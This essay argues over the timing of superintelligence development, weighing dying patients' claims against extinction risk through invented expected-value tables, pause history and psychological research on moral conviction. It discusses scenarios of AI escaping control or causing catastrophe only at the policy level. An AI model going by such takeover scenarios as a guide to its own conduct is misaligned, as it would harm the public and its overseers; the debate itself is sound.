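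The two risks also differ in whether anyone can compensate the people who bear them. Hansson wants a fair system of shared risks to compensate for inequalities that disease and disability cause. A government that makes patients wait can spend more on research into their illnesses, pay for existing drugs and speed up specialized medical AI. None of this makes up for a lost life, but it gives patients something in return for waiting, whereas a developer could compensate nobody after an extinction.

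Patients can also campaign to end a pause while it lasts, but this can have an effect only if the government asks voters from time to time whether to continue it. People who voted for a two-year pause have not agreed to a twenty-year one, and after twenty years many of them would be among the old and sick.

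## Why urgency does not by itself choose a policy

A legislator who accepts that dying patients have an urgent claim on her still has to decide what to vote for. She could pay for cancer research, speed up clinical trials, subsidize data centers or oppose a pause in AI development, and she can't work out from the patients' claim alone which would help them most. A colleague convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone has the same difficulty, because a badly designed pause could make that more likely. In the four-premise form of the argument, urgency strengthens the premise about rescue but not the factual premises or the claim that no stronger duty conflicts with it.

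### Cures without superintelligence

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, though people who argue for speed often write as if humanity must build superintelligence soon or go without its cures. They would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and Yudkowsky was an accelerationist for several years. They also concede that superintelligence could cure cancer and heart disease far sooner than human researchers could. But they expect it to kill the patients along with everyone else, so they think sick people have better chances with gene therapy, cancer vaccines, specialized medical AI, and preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them.

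The last suggestion is unproven, since nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. The others are real, but a patient needs to know how much slower they are. Suppose a woman with a slow-growing cancer has a 10% chance that ordinary research will cure her in time, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 60%. If she considers only her own survival, superintelligence is the better bet as long as its chance of killing everyone is below about 83%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is greater than that, so on their view she should wait. Someone who puts the danger at 20% can't argue that waiting is better for her, and has to appeal to the interests of her healthy neighbors, who would gain much less from the gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to take it. One patient who has answered publicly, Pierson, would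 rather wait.

In November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed in Townhall that AI companies redirect the computing power they already have. He cites an estimate that the leading developers use less than 40% of it to run their models for users, and says the rest goes toward a race to build AI that creates its own successors. He wants each developer to promise at least 75% of its computing power to businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. Outside evaluators, whom companies have already agreed to admit, would check that they keep the promise. He also wants President Trump to aim the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up science, at curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029. Developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the program.

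Thayer's quota limits only the share of its computing power that a company uses to build better AI, so a company that now uses 60% could keep using the same amount under a 25% limit once its total capacity had grown 2.4 times. A company could also meet the quota by serving users with chatbots and image generators rather than by working on cures. Thayer believes that computation rather than ideas may now limit biomedical discovery, and he calls a cure by the end of the term "very doable". Even if he is right about discovery, clinical trials alone could take longer than the two years he allows. He recalls that Richard Nixon and Joe Biden made similar promises about cancer and did not keep them. His essay is more useful as a reminder that someone who cares about cancer patients can ask for the same computers to be used differently, without asking for more powerful AI.

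The best reply to the charge of a false choice is that general systems might be so much faster than the alternatives that the alternatives hardly matter. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) briefly discusses the objection that an "army of super-Einsteins" would help surprisingly little, because science depends on observations that sometimes take many years. He takes the objection seriously but thinks that superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks, for instance by using robots to gather far more data, though new bottlenecks would then appear. If he is right, advocates of ordinary research can't claim that patients lose nothing when general systems are delayed.

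But Nielsen's argument creates a problem for the accelerationist. He thinks the danger comes from how much power a technology gives people, whether or not anyone loses control of it. A perfectly obedient system that could design any drug could also help a small group design a plague. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a few ordinary people do catastrophic damage, and he expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery. Specialized medical AI carries this risk too, because much of the knowledge needed to stop viruses also helps in making them more dangerous. It is probably still the safer choice, because it couldn't run companies or attack computer networks, but its advocates should count its risks too.

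### When a mistake cannot be undone

People can sensibly risk many mistakes because they can correct them afterward. To see how much this matters, suppose that building superintelligence now has a 95% chance of gaining 100 units of value and a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90, since some people die in the meantime. Never building it is worth 0. (All of these numbers are invented.)

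| Choice | If it would go well (95%) | If it would go badly (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait a year and learn which case holds | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting and learning is nearly twice as good as building now, because people can cancel a launch that would have gone badly. Building now looks attractive only when it isn't compared with waiting. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what people learn. If they learn nothing, they suffer the losses from the delay and then face the same risk.

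The size of the loss also matters. If a failed launch meant a loss of only 100, because people could switch the system off and repair the damage, building now would be worth 90 and waiting at most 85.5. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the loss from a failure would be more than 190. Self-driving cars, which regulators can take off the road, are closer to the case where the damage can be repaired.

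The example also shows that a risk needn't be high to justify waiting. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a pause even if the risk of ruin is only 5%, and criticizes people who think a pause makes sense only if the risk is above 50%.

A year of research could be worth the wait without bringing perfect knowledge. If safety tests never raised a false alarm, they would need to catch only 19% of the systems that would go badly for waiting to be better than building now. Even that may be hard. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) warns in his title that *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Nielsen argues that evidence may be hard to get because nobody can describe in detail the routes to catastrophe that take superhuman intelligence to find. Researchers who think of a plausible route are also reluctant to publish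 it.

At a risk of 5%, waiting without learning is worse than building now, which seems to weaken the case for delay. But Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At that risk, building now is worth −450 in the example, and never building is much better than building now or waiting a year and then building anyway. With these payoffs, building now is worth less than nothing once the risk exceeds about 9%. To justify delay, people who think the danger is moderate therefore need to show that waiting would teach them something, while people as worried as Irving have a reason to hold back even if it teaches them nothing.

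The most serious objection to waiting is that a pause might never end, as wolajacy fears. In the example, waiting and learning is worth 85.5 only if people build the system once they know it is safe. If there is a probability p that the pause becomes permanent, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 85.5, which is less than the 45 from building now if p exceeds about 47%. If tests caught only half of the bad systems, waiting would be worth at most 60.5, and building now would be better if p exceeded about 26%.

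Some pauses on research have ended within a few years, while others have lasted. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017. But in 2015, Congress barred the FDA from considering clinical trials that involve genetically edited embryos. That ban expires with each year's budget, and Congress has kept renewing it. An expiry date therefore offers some protection against a pause becoming permanent, but does not guarantee that the pause will end.

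Three cases can't show whether an AI pause would have a 10% or a 60% chance of becoming permanent. The embryo ban has lasted partly because few companies would profit from lifting it, whereas many would profit from ending an AI pause.

### How pauses and races backfire

The Harvard philosopher who wants to save lives and the campaigner who wants to prevent extinction can both have the right aim and still choose a policy that doesn't achieve it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Several involve people getting around the pause. Work could go underground or move to less scrupulous developers, countries could cheat on an agreement, and an exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where there is less democratic oversight. Other harms are political. A campaign could cause AI companies to unite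 defensively and sideline safety researchers, or lead to rules that create paperwork without reducing any serious risk.

Bostrom also worries that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could make up for lost time all at once when it ended. If the effective computing power that a given sum buys tripled each year, then after a two-year pause a company could train a system with nine times as much as before for the same money, without having seen how the systems in between behave.

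A race can go wrong in corresponding ways:

| What goes wrong | With a pause | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers gain ground | Work moves underground or to places with weaker rules | Careful companies cut back on testing to keep up |
| Secrecy grows | Research moves into military programs | Governments and companies hide their work from rivals |
| The public loses trust | People mock the warnings when nothing happens | An accident turns people against all AI, including medical tools |
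| Change comes too suddenly | Developers use several years of better chips at once | New systems arrive before anyone understands the old ones |
| Power becomes concentrated | A state builds a large apparatus to enforce the pause | The winner becomes too powerful for anyone to restrain |
| The result is permanent | A short pause becomes a ban | A launch goes wrong and nobody can reverse it |

A race could even lead to a badly designed pause. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the company Gladstone AI and has written about AI risk for the US government, expects an accident that kills people. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews Harris and his brother Edouard. Jeremie Harris imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying, after which the American and Chinese presidents negotiate directly. He doesn't think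 there would be a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he says the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist yet. If he is right, people who oppose every pause today may get one anyway, drawn up in a panic and with no reliable means of enforcement. A pause adopted today would have the same verification problem.

Campaigners for a pause disagree with their critics about when to ask for one. A reader of the post about a 5% risk worried that if people demanded a pause before each new model and were wrong each time, the idea would be ridiculed by the time the world needed it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* answers that governments can't stop AI the moment they decide to, because slowing down takes time, and that achieving one pause would make later ones more likely. Recent events are modest evidence against the worry about false alarms. The 2023 letter failed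 to stop the training of models beyond GPT-4, and GPT-5 came out without a catastrophe, yet in September 2026 about two-thirds of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI. That summer's hacking incidents may have contributed more to this support than any campaign did.

A list of dangers doesn't show how likely each one is, and a list of fourteen looks more alarming than it should because some of them exclude each other. The same campaign can't both be ignored and lead to a totalitarian system of enforcement. A government needs an estimate for the specific policy it is considering. Suppose it thinks a one-year pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by two percentage points, a 25% chance of changing nothing and a 15% chance of raising the risk by three points. On average, the pause lowers the risk by 0.75 points. On the fullest count of deaths from delay, it has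 to lower the risk by 0.76 points to save as many people now alive as it loses. So even a pause that will probably lower the risk can lose about as many people as it saves, and a small improvement in its design can determine whether it saves more.

### What a cure leaves out

A policy can serve its aim well and still leave people's other moral concerns unanswered. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a writer with a background in biology, noticed that both worried and enthusiastic tech leaders were responding to public hostility to AI by promising to cure cancer. She thinks this misunderstands what people fear. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Work gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives as well as an income, and she points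 to polling in which Americans strongly preferred a response to AI that creates good jobs to one that pays people directly.

Teslo calls curing disease a noble mission. But she considers a vague promise of cures "fundamentally not worth it" if it comes with a permanent loss of standing for most human beings. She suspects curing cancer appeals to AI leaders because people still agree about how to value health but have become less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose.

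A patient could reply that dead people have no agency at all, and that a long illness takes away work, independence and control more thoroughly than any machine. This reply is strong if the only way to get the cure is to accept a loss of agency. Teslo doesn't claim to settle whether the cure requires that loss. If it doesn't, a developer can't use the cure to justify the loss. A drug company can't justify polluting a town's river by pointing to the patients it has cured, unless it couldn't have made the drug without the pollution. Similarly, a lab that wants to hand management of the economy to AI has to show that the handover itself would help patients.

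The survey doesn't show how people would weigh jobs against the cure, since someone can worry about jobs and still want the cure more. Teslo's suggestion that complaints about data centers' water and electricity stand in for a deeper fear is also a conjecture, since some people may just dislike higher bills.

She has since gone further. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that she said the stated goal of technology was, for the first time, to reduce human agency, and that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon answered that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that betting on the machine world has been the best predictor of success for decades. His answer may explain why companies behave as they do, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept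 that behavior.

### What moral conviction does to judgment

Linda Skitka and her colleagues study how people behave when they see an opinion as a matter of right and wrong. They measure this by asking how far a person's position reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions. In four studies published in 2005, people with stronger moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend or neighbor. When the researchers brought together groups whose members disagreed about a moral issue, the groups were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme people's opinions were and how important those opinions were to them.

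The political scientist Timothy Ryan found in *No Compromise* (2017) that people who see an issue in moral terms are more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up money for the sake of their position. This held for economic issues as well as social ones such as abortion. The same is probably true of AI. Someone who thinks any slowdown is murder will find it hard to negotiate over a six-month one, and someone who thinks every new model puts humanity at risk may reject a rule that reduces the risk but still allows new models.

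Moral conviction can also make evidence seem irrelevant. In a 2016 study, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed about 1,000 Americans on genetically modified food. Of the 64% who opposed it, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. Other psychologists have argued that many of these people were worried about consequences and would reconsider if they believed the food was safe. One way to find out is to ask what evidence would change someone's mind. An accelerationist who would want speed at any level of risk isn't relying on the factual premises, and neither is a skeptic who would want to ban even a system that everyone agreed was safe.

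Even people who agree about the facts may still oppose each other. In *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, an interview with Shapira, Michael Vassar put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the tens of percent. Vassar, who once ran the institute that Yudkowsky founded, nevertheless called the people who campaign for a pause "bad people".

A second line of research concerns sympathy. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to a charity for hungry children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In another experiment, the researchers first told some participants that people tend to give more to a victim they can identify. This made them give less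 to the girl but no more to the statistical victims.

A 2016 review of 41 studies, however, found that identifying a victim increased help only slightly on average. Another team repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect, although the donations this time were hypothetical. A speaker who tells one patient's story may therefore gain less from it than advertisers believe.

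Even a small effect could matter in the timing debate, though it doesn't always favor the same side. A man with cancer is an identifiable victim, while a possible extinction has no particular victim because it would kill everyone. Prospect magazine connects this with the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine, a difference he called the "Promethean gap". The magazine observes that people can picture a mushroom cloud but not "loss of control over superintelligence". But most people who would die because of a pause are statistical victims too, like the patients who die while a regulator considers a drug.

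### Speakers who profit from their conclusions

Accelerationists who run AI companies would make money from faster development, and people who warn about AI sell books and raise donations. These financial interests don't refute either side's arguments. The expected values in the table above would be the same if an investor had calculated them.

A speaker's stake in a prediction matters when he asks people to take his word for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cure cancer within ten years. An independent expert would predict a cure in 80% of cases where one was coming and 20% of cases where one wasn't, so hearing the expert predict it should raise the listener's confidence to 80%. The head of a company that needs investors might predict a cure in 90% of cases where one was coming and 80% of cases where one wasn't, so the same prediction from him should raise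 the listener's confidence only to about 53%. The listener has learned very little from him and should look at the trials instead, though his stake doesn't make a cure any less likely.

Prospect argues that profit and rivalry can't fully explain why pressing ahead seems morally courageous to many people in charge of AI. They picture cured diseases and cosmic expansion in rich detail, so hesitation looks to them like the greater danger. The magazine contrasts this view with what it thinks people learned from the twentieth century, that a magnificent future can't by itself justify treating people in the present as expendable. A sincere belief can mislead someone as thoroughly as a financial interest can, and its influence is harder to detect because there is nothing to disclose.

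### The case for urgent language

Urgent language about AI can still be appropriate, because some emergencies are real and neutral words can make them hard to see. Economists can write the death of everyone as a variable, and officials can describe patients who die during a delay as an "opportunity cost". Skitka's research also partly supports moral conviction. She and Christopher Bauman found that people with strong moral convictions about the candidates or issues in American presidential elections were more likely to vote. If everyone with a serious worry about AI had toned it down to avoid offending anyone, voters might never have heard of the problem.

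Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when people asked whether they should move into AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she says she won't hedge that advice any longer, because AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She doesn't claim to know this, and says there may be more time. Giving firm advice anyway is reasonable if a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other. A doctor who suspects meningitis, for example, tells parents to go to the hospital at once, before anyone has confirmed it. But her advice also has a downside, because she is asking people to leave work that she says was saving children's lives.

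The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* compares American voters to the passengers who fought the hijackers of United Airlines Flight 93 on September 11, 2001, and urges them to take power from the AI companies: "Not later, not in a year. Now." The writer admits to being uncomfortable with the comparison and to having been wrong about AI before. The passengers knew from phone calls that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, so they had almost nothing to lose. Voters have far less certain evidence and a lot to lose if they act badly. But the essay emphasizes that the passengers voted before they acted, and it asks Americans to use their elected representatives, so even its urgent appeal leaves room for argument about what to do.

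AIDS activism in the United States shows both the usefulness and the limits of urgent language. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters and accused the agency of letting people die while it studied drugs. They were right about the emergency. Over the next few years, the FDA let more patients take experimental drugs outside trials and created a faster route to approval. By then, many doctors were giving AZT to people who had HIV but no symptoms, reasonably expecting early treatment to prolong their lives. The Concorde trial tested this on 1,749 people. After three years, 92% of those who had started AZT immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

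Some of the activists changed their minds about fast drug approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of the protest movement, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a large trial had shown whether it helped people live longer. Other activists were furious, because patients were dying and the drug looked promising. Both groups had lost friends to AIDS and wanted to help the patients who were still alive.
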